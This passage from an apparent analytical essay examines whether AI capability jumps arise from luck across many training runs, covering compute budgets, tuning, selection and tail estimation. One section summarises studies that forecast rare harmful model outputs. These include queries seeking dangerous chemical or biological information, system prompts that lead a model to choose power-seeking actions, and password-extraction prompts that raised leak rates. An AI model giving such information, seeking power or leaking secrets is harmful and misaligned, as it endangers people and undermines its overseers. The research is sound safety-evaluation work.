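| Runs | Chance of at least one success | Median best score | Median best score if success were impossible |
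|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 74.0 | 64.9 |
| 300 | 95% | 76.5 | 65.7 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 78.0 | 66.4 |

With ten runs, the possibility of success hardly affects the median best result. At about 70 runs, at least one success becomes more likely than not, and the median moves to the upper cluster. It then rises slowly again as the number of successful runs grows.

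This is the strongest case for jumps that come from chance. In the earlier comparison of tails, it seemed that luck alone could plausibly explain a large jump only if the tail was at least exponential, but that comparison covered only distributions with a single peak. Here both clusters have thin, normal tails, and the size of the jump depends on the distance between the clusters, even if the spread within each is tiny. A few hundred runs are usually enough for a jump of ten points, and a developer with only ten runs has a one-in-ten chance of the same jump. A competitor who copied the recipe exactly would still fail in 99% of runs.

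### What failed runs cannot reveal

Two clusters are also the hardest case for extreme-value extrapolation. Suppose that all *n* runs so far have failed, with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *f*₀ be the density of failed scores. The probability density of these results under the mixture is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *f*₀(*x*₁) × … × *f*₀(*x*ₙ)

This expression does not include *F*₁, the distribution of successful runs, so the observed scores would be equally likely whether successful runs scored 75, 85 or 95 points. No statistical method can find the upper cluster from these scores alone, even if it fits their tail carefully.

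The failures limit *p* only loosely. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of *n* failures in a row solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is approximately 3/*n*. By this measure, *p* could be as high as 26% after ten failures, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand. In the counting experiment, all 250 one-layer models of a given width failed on the longer sequences. On their own, these failures show only that *p* was below about 1.2%, though Zhao and colleagues take results like this as evidence of a minimum size for learning the task.

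The theorems about maxima still apply to the mixture, but they describe the upper cluster and become useful only when the number of runs is much larger than 1/*p*. A tail fitted to fewer runs usually describes only the failed runs. In the example, a normal curve fitted to the failed runs gives a single run about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of reaching 75 points, while the true chance is 1 in 200.

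Assuming a heavier tail doesn't solve the problem. A power law with *α* = 3 and the same mean and standard deviation as the failed runs gives a chance of about 1 in 500, which is much closer. But nothing in the failed runs justifies choosing that distribution, and the estimate would be the same if the upper cluster were at 95 or did not exist.

Successes in smaller models are more informative. If 1%, 3% and 9% of runs learn an ability at three successive sizes, continuing the trend in log-odds predicts that about a quarter will at the next size. Zhao and colleagues' addition results suggest that this could work, because the success probability changed gradually after the first successes. The method needs a test for the ability in advance and many runs, since 300 runs with a success probability of 1% give only three successes on average. It would fail for an ability that the smaller models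 cannot learn at all, or if success became less likely with size, as it did for a while on the counting task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single model is a poor guide to what models of its size can do.

Forecasting that some surprising ability will appear may be easier than forecasting which one. If each run had an independent 1% chance of learning each of 100 abilities, about 63% of runs would learn at least one. Baherwani and colleagues interpret their results as supporting a similar earlier hypothesis, in which a language model learns many separate skills abruptly and the sum of these small jumps looks like smooth progress.

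This picture would fit the small differences between seeds in broad test scores. Suppose a test covers 1,000 equally weighted abilities. The result for 900 of them is the same in every run, and each run has an independent 50% chance of learning each of the other 100. Scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points across runs, yet two runs would differ on 50 abilities on average. If a developer trained ten such models and kept the one with the best score, each discarded model would still have about 20 abilities that the chosen one lacks.

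## How many draws developers take and how independent they are

Most training runs are small experiments that could never set a frontier record, but developers use them to choose the recipe for the few large runs that could. Premise 2 treats the frontier as the best of many sufficiently independent runs, so it matters which runs count as draws.

### Four kinds of run

| Kind of run | What differs between runs | How many |
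|---|---|---|
| Repeated seeds | Only chance factors | Usually 3 to 10 per recipe in published work on language models above a billion parameters |
| Hyperparameter trials | Settings such as the learning rate | Hundreds per model size for small models |
| Recipe experiments | Data, architecture or training method | Undisclosed, but probably very many |
| Full-scale runs | Potentially everything | Few |

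Developers take fewer draws with larger models because each run takes more computation. If a model and its training data grow in proportion, the computation grows with the square of the model's size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. In their main experiment, they tried 867 combinations of settings at 4 million parameters, 128 at 134 million and 64 at 268 million.

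### What the budgets allow

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research computing went to the runs that produced their released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. It was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

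The estimates are rough. A single model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. But the share spent on final runs was small at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing and the other two spent only $141 million and $216 million.

These shares limit the number of full-scale draws. If OpenAI had spent its whole research budget on runs as expensive as those behind its released models, it could have afforded about ten per model, counting the released one. The same calculation gives about eight for Z.ai and four for MiniMax. The real numbers must be lower, since the money also paid for other work. Denain and Wu add that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so each dollar buys less training. If seeds change broad scores by about a point,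 as in the more variable of the experiments described earlier, even the best of ten draws would score only about 1.5 points above the average.

Training a model a tenth the size of a released one costs about a hundredth as much, so the rest of OpenAI's budget could have paid for more than 900 such runs per released model, or more than 90,000 runs at a hundredth of the size. Repeating only the reinforcement learning would also add full-size draws for less money than repeating full training runs.

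The leading developers do not publish how many training runs they do, how many they abandon or what the unreleased models scored. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, but this figure does not separate final runs from experiments. There also seems to be no public count of the large models that all developers train in a year, and runs that don't lead to a release usually leave no public trace.

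It is also unclear how fast the number of runs is growing. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs may absorb most of the extra money. If the number of full-scale runs quadrupled every year, a new record would be set in about three years out of four, even without better recipes. If the number stayed constant, records would become rarer. Spending totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, partly because they include the cost of serving users and partly because computation gets cheaper.

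### The best of the trials already made

A developer with a log of its trials can at least work out how much its best score owes to their number. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number they made. The estimate for *n* trials is a sum over the observed scores *v*:

Expected best of *n* = Σ *v* × [P(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(score < *v*)ⁿ]

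The probabilities are proportions of the logged trials, and the bracketed term is the chance that *v* is the highest of *n* draws from the log.

Suppose that four trials scored 60, 61, 63 and 68. The estimate is 63 for one trial, 64.6 for two and 66.3 for four. For larger *n* it would approach 68 but never exceed it, because the formula resamples the same four scores. The curve would flatten even if a fifth trial could easily have reached 80. Card and colleagues therefore make no claim about results beyond the trials that were run.

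The estimate for four trials is lower than the 68 the developer got because the formula can draw the same trial more than once. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares this formula with a version that draws each trial at most once, which gives 65.2 for two trials. That version is right on average, but in the paper's simulations its estimates varied more from sample to sample and had a larger mean squared error than the original's.

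Which method looks better can depend on the number of trials. Card and colleagues tuned two text classifiers, a neural network and a simpler model, with 50 trials each. The simpler model had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more.

Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, tried to predict just one trial ahead. If *F* is the distribution of scores between 0 and 1, trial *k* + 1 raises the expected best by

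∫ *F*(*x*)ᵏ (1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x*

They estimate this from the log and prove a limit on the error, but with 100 trials that limit is 1.3, which is more than the whole scale. The formula itself is more useful. Its integrand is largest when *F* = *k*/(*k* + 1), so the 101st trial can raise the expected best score by at most 0.37 points on a 100-point scale, whatever the distribution. A single trial can still produce a large jump, but only rarely.

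### Tuning approaches a limit

Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) derives a shape for random search, where each trial picks its settings at random from a fixed range. Near the best settings, the prediction error rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. The settings whose error is within *g* of the minimum therefore fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √*g*. If *γ* independent directions matter, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to *g*^(*γ*/2), and so is the chance that a trial lands inside it.

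The number *γ* is the effective number of hyperparameters. It is often lower than the number a developer tunes, because some settings hardly affect the result. After *M* trials, the best one typically falls where the chance of doing at least as well is about 1/*M*, which gives

gap to the best possible error ∝ *M*^(−2/*γ*)

The best result therefore belongs to the tail class with a ceiling. Doubling the number of trials halves the remaining gap to that ceiling if *γ* is 2, but removes only about 21% of it if *γ* is 6, because the gap is then multiplied by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79.

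| Effective hyperparameters | Gap left after 2 times as many trials | Gap left after 10 times as many trials | Increase in trials needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 2 times |
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 79% | 46% | 8 times |

This is the noiseless case. Real trials differ by seed, and Lourie, He and Cho model this variation as normally distributed noise of constant size. They tested the theory with 1,024 trials in each of three settings: pre-training a language model with 33 million parameters, fine-tuning a text model and training an image classifier. The predicted distribution closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of trials. They also retrained eight configurations of the image classifier 128 times each. Scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration, and the standard deviation was roughly constant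 among the better ones, at about 0.12 percentage points.

After enough trials, noise matters more than tuning. In the noiseless case with *γ* = 2, the average gap is the range of errors divided by *M* + 1, so if the range is 10 points, 99 trials leave an average gap of 0.1 points. With seed noise of 0.12 points, further trials would largely select for lucky seeds. The noise removes the strict limit on the best score, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues describe as a heavy-tailed case. But because a normal distribution has thin tails, the luckiest of a thousand seeds at the best settings would gain only about 0.4 points on average.

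Lourie, He and Cho assumed this shape and used 48 trials to give informative confidence bands for searches of more than 48 trials. Card and colleagues had not attempted this. Bands that assumed no shape became uninformative after 8 trials.

*Small-Scale Experiments* applies the theory to models of different sizes. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best prediction error rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Ten random trials therefore have a 56% chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and a 96% chance at the larger. The estimated *γ* also fell with size and reached one, though this was the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. A lower *γ* could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In one worked example, getting equally close to the best takes 14 trials when *γ* = 1, 100 when *γ* = 2 and 858 when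 *γ* = 3.

Small models need much more tuning than large ones. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues used only 4 or 16 tuning trials per model size, they could not see the usual relation between size and prediction error, but with 256 trials they could estimate it accurately. A forecaster who compares a well-tuned large model with badly tuned small ones could therefore see a jump caused by the difference in tuning.

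If these trends continue up to frontier size, a few trials would find nearly the best settings, and luck in tuning would contribute little to jumps. But the experiments varied seven settings of one type of model, trained on one collection of text. A new training method or data set changes the best possible error, and developers can't tell from earlier trials by how much. The theory is also about prediction error, but in the Qwen2.5 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, runs with similar errors on the training text formed separate clusters on exam questions.

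### Shared data, code and ideas

Runs at one company usually share most of their data and code, so they are more alike than the same number of independent runs would be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that models trained on the same text that reached the same prediction error got similar scores on several other tests, even when their architectures differed.

Ideas also spread between companies through publications, rumours and training on the outputs of a competitor's models, according to Denain and Wu. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. Two developers may therefore try the same improvement at about the same time, and both may overlook a better one.

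A simple way to model this is to split the random term into a part that all runs share and a part specific to each run:

*score* = *μ* + *σ*(√*ρ* × shared term + √(1 − *ρ*) × own term)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two runs. Picking the best run benefits only from differences between runs, so its expected lead over the centre is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With 100 independent runs, a centre of 60 and a spread of 2, the expected best score is 65.0. If the runs have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 63.5, the same as for 16 independent runs, so the effective number of runs is 16. For 1,000 runs with the same correlation, the effective number is only about 56.

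The shared term can still cause surprises. In the example, the correlation lowers the average best score but raises its standard deviation from 0.9 points to 1.5, because shared luck shifts every run's score in the same direction. If many developers adopted the same unusually good data set, for instance, all their models might improve at once. Counting runs does not help predict that kind of jump. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *ρ* for frontier runs, so the effective number of runs is even less certain than the actual number.

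### The winner's curse

A run chosen for its high score tends to score lower when retested, as in the earlier example of test noise. This drop is called the winner's curse, and its size depends on what is repeated.

Suppose a developer tries 100 recipes once each. The standard deviations are 2 points for recipe quality, 1 point for seed variation and 2 points for test noise. If these are independent and normally distributed, their variances add up to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, so measured scores have a standard deviation of 3. On average, the best of the 100 scores will be about 7.5 points above the mean, but part of that lead comes from a lucky seed and test noise, so it should shrink if the developer retrains and retests the winning recipe.

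| What the developer does with the winner | What still contributes to the lead | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the original score | Recipe, seed and test noise | 7.5 points |
| Tests the same model on new questions | Recipe and seed | 4.2 points |
| Trains the recipe again with a new seed | Recipe | 3.3 points |

Users of the winning model therefore get the benefit of the 4.2 points, while a competitor who copies the recipe should expect only 3.3.

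Dodge and colleagues note that researchers often report only the best model from a search, which makes it hard to tell how many draws they took. They also cite RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that did better partly because its developers did more tuning.

### How selection turns luck into drift

So far, each run has been a draw around a centre that moves for separate reasons. In practice, developers use the best recipe from one round of experiments as the starting point for the next. The winner's advantage then becomes part of the centre:

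new centre = old centre + (recipe variance / total variance) × lead of the best measured score

In the example, this is 4/9 of 7.5 points, or 3.3 points per round. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

Suppose the developer can do 500 runs. If it tries 500 variants of the original recipe at once, the best is on average 4.0 points better than the original. If it instead does five rounds of 100, each starting from the previous round's winner, the average improvement is 16.7 points, provided the variants differ as much in every round as in the first.

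The luck also averages out over several rounds. The standard deviation of the total improvement is nearly half its average after one round, but only about a fifth after five. The results would show a fairly steady upward trend, even though every step came from picking the best of a hundred trials.

The number of runs and the drift are then not separate causes of progress. In the example, increasing the number of runs per round from 100 to 1,000 raises the drift from 3.3 to 4.3 points per round. Nearly every round produces a better recipe, whereas records would soon become rare if the draws were independent and came from a fixed distribution.

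A trend fitted to past scores already includes the gains from this selection. A forecaster who extends the trend and also counts every small experiment as a draw would count the same luck twice. The extreme-draw model should cover only the variation that remains after developers choose the final recipe. This variation comes from the few full-scale runs and any repeats of the later training stages. *n* is probably ten or fewer full-scale runs per released model, plus an unknown number of repeats, which use less compute.

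Choosing a recipe from small runs works less well if the best recipe changes with model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. One position was better at the sizes they tested, but the predicted winner for much larger models depended on whether they assumed that both designs would eventually reach the same error. A developer might therefore discover only in a full-scale run that a recipe is much better or worse than expected, and outsiders might see the result as a jump.

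Drift from selection also needs new variation. If developers kept tuning the same settings, they would get close to the best possible result and further rounds would add little. Continued progress depends on new ideas about data and methods, and the value of these ideas may vary far more than the effect of a seed or a learning rate. If a few ideas are much better than the rest, a single round could still produce a large jump. The tuning experiments do not show how likely this is, because they measured the tail only for settings within one recipe.

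## Whether a tail can be estimated from the runs observed

To estimate the probability of a large jump, a forecaster has to know the tail of the distribution beyond the best run so far. Researchers have had some success with this kind of extrapolation on a related problem, predicting a finished model's worst response across a very large number of queries.

### Forecasting rare responses from a small test

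A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. If one query in a million leads to a harmful response, the test will probably miss it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulation of realistic use becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast such responses before any occur. Because responses are partly random, each query has some probability *p* of producing the behaviour, even if it did not do so in the test.

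1. Measure *p* for each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many responses.
2. Convert *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

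Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest probability is 0.01% and the highest is 0.1%. Between the 1-in-100 query and the 1-in-1,000 query, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line is straight, −ln *p* falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 2%.

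Fitting a straight line amounts to assuming that the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution with the shape *ξ* fixed at zero, so Jones and colleagues estimate only the line's slope and intercept. They justify the assumption partly by an analogy with training, in which a model's prediction error tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. They suggest that searching more queries for the worst one is a similar kind of optimization.

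In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, designed to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead a Claude model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −ln *p* log-normal. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

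| What they forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one such response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability for any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
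| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability for harmful information were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated 34% of the time and the log-normal fit 72% of the time. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

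More data reduced the line's error much more than the log-normal fit's, because a larger sample does not correct a curve with the wrong shape. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the line's average error for the highest probability fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the log-normal error fell by less than 0.1. In estimates of the share of queries above a set probability, the log-normal error grew from 3.3 to 4.0.

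Jones and colleagues got smaller errors in a more realistic test, where they sampled whole responses and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. But when they averaged misaligned choices over groups of questions, the line and the log-normal fit had similar errors.

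Rough forecasts can still help with decisions. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to generate many attack queries with a cheap model or 10 to 100 times fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options' results differed more than a hundredfold, this rose to 79%. A developer choosing between many small training runs and a few large ones has a similar problem.

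*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict results for the other 70%. This is an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, while they extrapolated by factors of up to a thousand. In both studies, though, the two groups of queries came from the same distribution.

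### When the forecasts are too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where this method's errors come from. Some error is unavoidable with only ten scores, even if the tail is exactly exponential. If there are a hundred times as many queries after release as in the test, the highest score should rise by about 4.6 times the scale of the tail, but the forecast is too high by 1.5 times that scale on average. The method assumes that the best of 1,000 scores is a 1-in-1,000 score, when it could be much rarer or more common. A different rule for assigning these rarities can remove the average error, but individual forecasts will still be too high or too low.

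The forecast also tends to be too high if the tail is thinner than exponential and too low if it is heavier.

The forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of query. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. The hidden cluster of successful runs described earlier causes the same problem.

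The problem occurs with real prompts as well as invented examples. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled toxic in a collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The direction of the error depended on what they measured and how many test prompts they used. In a separate analysis of the same collection, they tried five scores, including the length and the toxicity of the reply. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four scores and too low for the fifth. For the probability of an offensive first word, the forecast was on average too low by 2.5 times the tail's scale with 1,000 prompts, and too high by 3.4 times that scale with 25,000.

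Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During additional training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts at random into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. But a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In one version of a game where the prompts are attempts to extract a password, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. They therefore blocked the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score.

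With that safeguard, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 under ordinary training against leaks. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler method left the models working normally and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

A developer can do something loosely similar for training runs by choosing settings that make the runs more alike, as researchers did to stabilize BERT-Large. But Schwarzer and Niekum's method requires scores from many deployment-sized groups. Collecting these is practical for prompts, but each group of training runs would require training hundreds or thousands of extra models.

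### Why training runs are harder

Jones and colleagues had 100,000 queries per topic, and the model could score most of them in a single pass. With that many queries, they could check each forecast against queries they had held back, and they found that the straight line beat the log-normal fit. A developer probably has ten or fewer full-scale runs per released model, and nobody has tens of thousands of frontier models on which to do the same check.

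The queries also came from one distribution and went to one fixed model, whereas developers keep changing their data and methods, and with them the distribution of runs. Even a mismatch between groups of prompts can increase the error. When Schwarzer and Niekum used only the mildest family of prompts for the test and other families for deployment, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different extremes. So even if ordinary runs look much the same from year to year, premise 3 may be false.

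A small change in the tail can greatly change the chance of a jump. Suppose that the tail is exponential and that a run counts as a jump if it exceeds some threshold by at least five times the tail's initial scale. If the scale then grows by a fifth, a jump becomes 2.3 times as likely. With 50 runs above the threshold each year, the estimated scale would typically change by about a fifth between years by chance alone, so a forecaster could easily miss the real growth.

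Another advantage of queries is that *p* can give a warning before any harmful response occurs. For training runs, the equivalent would be a partial success that shows an ability is close. But in the string-copying experiments described earlier, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low until the ability appeared. A continuous score may therefore give no warning of the most important jumps.

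### What 500 runs would show

Suppose, generously, that a developer has 500 comparable runs and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the best 50, so the threshold is the score that one run in ten exceeds. A higher threshold would leave fewer scores to fit, and a lower one would let ordinary runs distort the estimate of the tail. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold.

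For the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, Belzile and Davison give a large-sample variance that implies a standard error for the shape of

(1 + *ξ*)/√50 ≈ 0.14 when *ξ* is near zero

If the estimate is zero, two standard errors either way cover shapes from −0.28 to 0.28. The tail could then be bounded, exponential or a power law. To see what this means for a forecast, note that the 1-in-1,000 run is one that only 1% of the runs above the threshold exceed. Its height above the threshold is

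*c*(100^*ξ* − 1)/*ξ*

where *c* is again the scale of the tail. At *ξ* = 0 this becomes *c* ln 100, or 4.6*c*. The table holds *c* fixed and changes only the shape.

| Shape *ξ* | Height of the 1-in-1,000 run | Height of the 1-in-10,000 run | Chance that one run lands more than 5*c* above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 2.6*c* | 3.1*c* | None |
| 0 | 4.6*c* | 6.9*c* | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.28 | 9.4*c* | 21*c* | 1 in 230 |

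If *c* is one benchmark point, the 1-in-1,000 run could be less than three points above the threshold or more than nine. Using only the best estimate of the tail's shape also understates the chance of a jump, because heavier tails raise that chance by more than thinner ones lower it. Averaging over the plausible shapes raises the chance in the last column from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 900.

The developer would also have to estimate *c*, but this makes the forecast of the 1-in-1,000 run more precise. By the formula in *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010), errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other, because a fit that makes the tail too heavy usually makes its scale too small. Allowing for both errors, the forecast has a standard error of about 1.1*c*, which gives a range of roughly 2.5*c* to 6.7*c*. The odds of a jump remain uncertain. If *c* moves with the shape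 in the typical way, the chance of landing more than 5*c* above the threshold ranges from zero to about 1 in 470.

Belzile and Davison saw something similar in summer rainfall from Padua. Their maximum-likelihood estimates of the shape varied with the threshold, but the estimated once-in-a-century rainfall stayed nearly constant. They had data from 3,311 rainy days, though, and they warn that these estimates can be badly biased in small samples.

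If scores are normally distributed, the fit also has a systematic error. Belzile and Davison explain that the tail of a normal distribution approaches the exponential type so slowly that a fit to real data gives a negative *ξ* and therefore a false ceiling. By their formula for the shape at a finite threshold, *ξ* appears to be −0.27 at the level that one run in ten exceeds and still −0.08 at the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. Extending the tail from the one-in-ten level with that level's shape would put the ceiling 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of ten thousand runs would exceed that ceiling 97% of the time.

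Reducing the standard error of the shape parameter to 0.05 would take 400 runs above the threshold, or 4,000 runs in all if the threshold still marked the top tenth of runs. Even then, a forecaster could barely distinguish a shape of zero from one of 0.1.

### What ten seeds would show

With ten seeds, the top tenth is a single run, but Belzile and Davison suggest having at least about 20 scores above the threshold. A forecaster could treat all ten runs as part of the tail, but the standard error of the shape would then be 0.32. Varying the shape by two standard errors either way would put the 1-in-1,000 run anywhere from 1.6*c* to about 120*c* above the threshold, again with *c* fixed. Even this range is only rough, because the large-sample formula is unreliable with so few runs.

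Ten seeds give a usable estimate of the centre and spread. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation is probably between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. A forecaster can then calculate the expected best of a thousand runs, but only by assuming the tail is normal. Ten seeds are too few to test that assumption, because the expected best of ten is similar for thin and heavy tails.

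Premise 4 is therefore currently false for full-scale runs. It is more plausible for a developer with hundreds of comparable smaller runs, but even that developer could estimate a 1-in-1,000 result only to within a wide range.

### Adding data or assumptions

A forecaster can get a more precise estimate by assuming a value for *ξ*. If *ξ* is zero, as Jones and colleagues assume for their scores, the best 50 runs determine *c* to within about 28% at two standard errors, which puts the 1-in-1,000 run between 3.3*c* and 5.9*c* above the threshold. Their experiments with held-out queries support this assumption, but there is no comparable evidence for training runs.

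Assuming a power law also makes the estimate more precise. The Hill estimator, a common method for heavy tails, averages the logarithms of the ratios of the top scores to the threshold. For a true shape of 1/3 and 50 runs, its standard error is about 0.05, compared with 0.19 for maximum likelihood. But it can only give a positive shape, so it cannot detect a bounded or exponential tail. Belzile and Davison note that shifting every score by the same amount changes the estimate, which is awkward for benchmarks with an arbitrary zero.

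Pooling combines data from several recipes, model sizes or tasks. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) develops this approach for heavy-tailed data, focusing on samples that share one tail shape. In theory, if ten recipes had the same shape, the top five of 50 runs from each would give about as precise an estimate of it as 500 runs of one recipe. But if half the recipes had a shape of −0.2 and half had 0.2, the pooled estimate would be close to zero and wrong for all of them.

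Pooling across tasks also helps less than it would with independent estimates, because the same lucky run may do well on many tasks. If the estimates from ten tasks were independent and equally precise, averaging them would cut the standard error by 68%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the reduction would be only 26%. It is also doubtful that the tasks share a tail shape, given how much the forecast errors of Schwarzer and Niekum differed between scores from the same collection of conversations.

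Small models could supply far more runs. By the earlier budget calculation, OpenAI could have paid for more than 90,000 runs at a hundredth of the size of each released model. Fitting the tail to the best tenth of those runs would estimate its shape with a standard error of about 0.01. The forecast would depend almost entirely on the assumption that large models have the same tail as small ones. In the addition and tuning experiments, however, the distribution of results changed with size. A developer could measure the shape at several sizes and extend the trend, but this would miss a cluster that appears only in larger models.

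A forecaster who cannot estimate the tail can still use the earlier rule for when records occur, which needs premise 3 but not premise 4. After 500 comparable runs, the chance that one of the next ten sets a record is 10/510, or about 2%. The rule does not give the chance that such a record will count as a jump.

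## Whether benchmark records look like the best of many draws

No one has enough comparable frontier runs to estimate the tail directly, but benchmark records allow an indirect check. If records are the best of many draws, the sizes of the improvements and the gaps between them should follow certain patterns.

Erdil and Sevilla looked for such patterns in two collections of records. The first has 1,731 world records in 25 categories of speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. The second has 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks from the website Papers with Code. The benchmark data end in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The speedruns are useful because each category has at least 50 records, while no benchmark has more than 13 improvements.

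### How large the improvements are

For benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla measured each improvement by how much it reduced the log-odds of an error. Their model of the *t*th improvement on a benchmark is

size = e^*α* × *t*^*β* × random factor

Here *α* varies between benchmarks, *β* sets how quickly improvements shrink, and the random factor is lognormal. The fitted *β* was −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about 27% as large as the first. With an average *α*, a first improvement would reduce an error rate from 20% to 16.8%, while a tenth improvement, also starting from 20%, would reduce it only to 19.1%.

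To test the model, they left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and forecast its size from the earlier ones. The table gives two measures of the error. The L2 error gives more weight to large misses.

| Forecast | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Improvements shrink exponentially | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Improvements shrink as a power of *t* | 16.9% | 10.6% |

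The power law was clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change, but this was a weak test because every held-out result was an improvement, so predicting no change was always wrong. The test also covered only the size of the next record, not its date. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla forecast both the size and the date, and their mean L2 error eight weeks ahead was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for no change. They could not tell whether a power law or an exponential described the benchmarks better.

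Individual improvements varied widely around the trend, and about two-thirds were within a factor of three of the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements about ten times the recent size happen roughly once in fifty, but their calculation uses a factor of 7.4. About 2% of the model's errors were that large. At the tenth record, an improvement ten times the recent size would reduce an error rate of 20% to 12.4%.

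These sizes are compatible with repeated draws from a distribution with a thin tail. If the log-odds of different runs were normally distributed, the margins between successive records would shrink roughly as *t*^(−0.5), and this exponent is within the 95% interval for *β* (−0.69 to −0.46). With an exponential tail, the margins would not shrink at all. The scatter is also compatible with a thin tail, because record margins would then be close to exponentially distributed, and about one in 63 would be more than 7.4 times the typical size (the geometric mean). Luck is therefore enough to explain one large improvement in fifty records. But improvements could also shrink for other reasons, for instance if researchers find the easiest ideas first.

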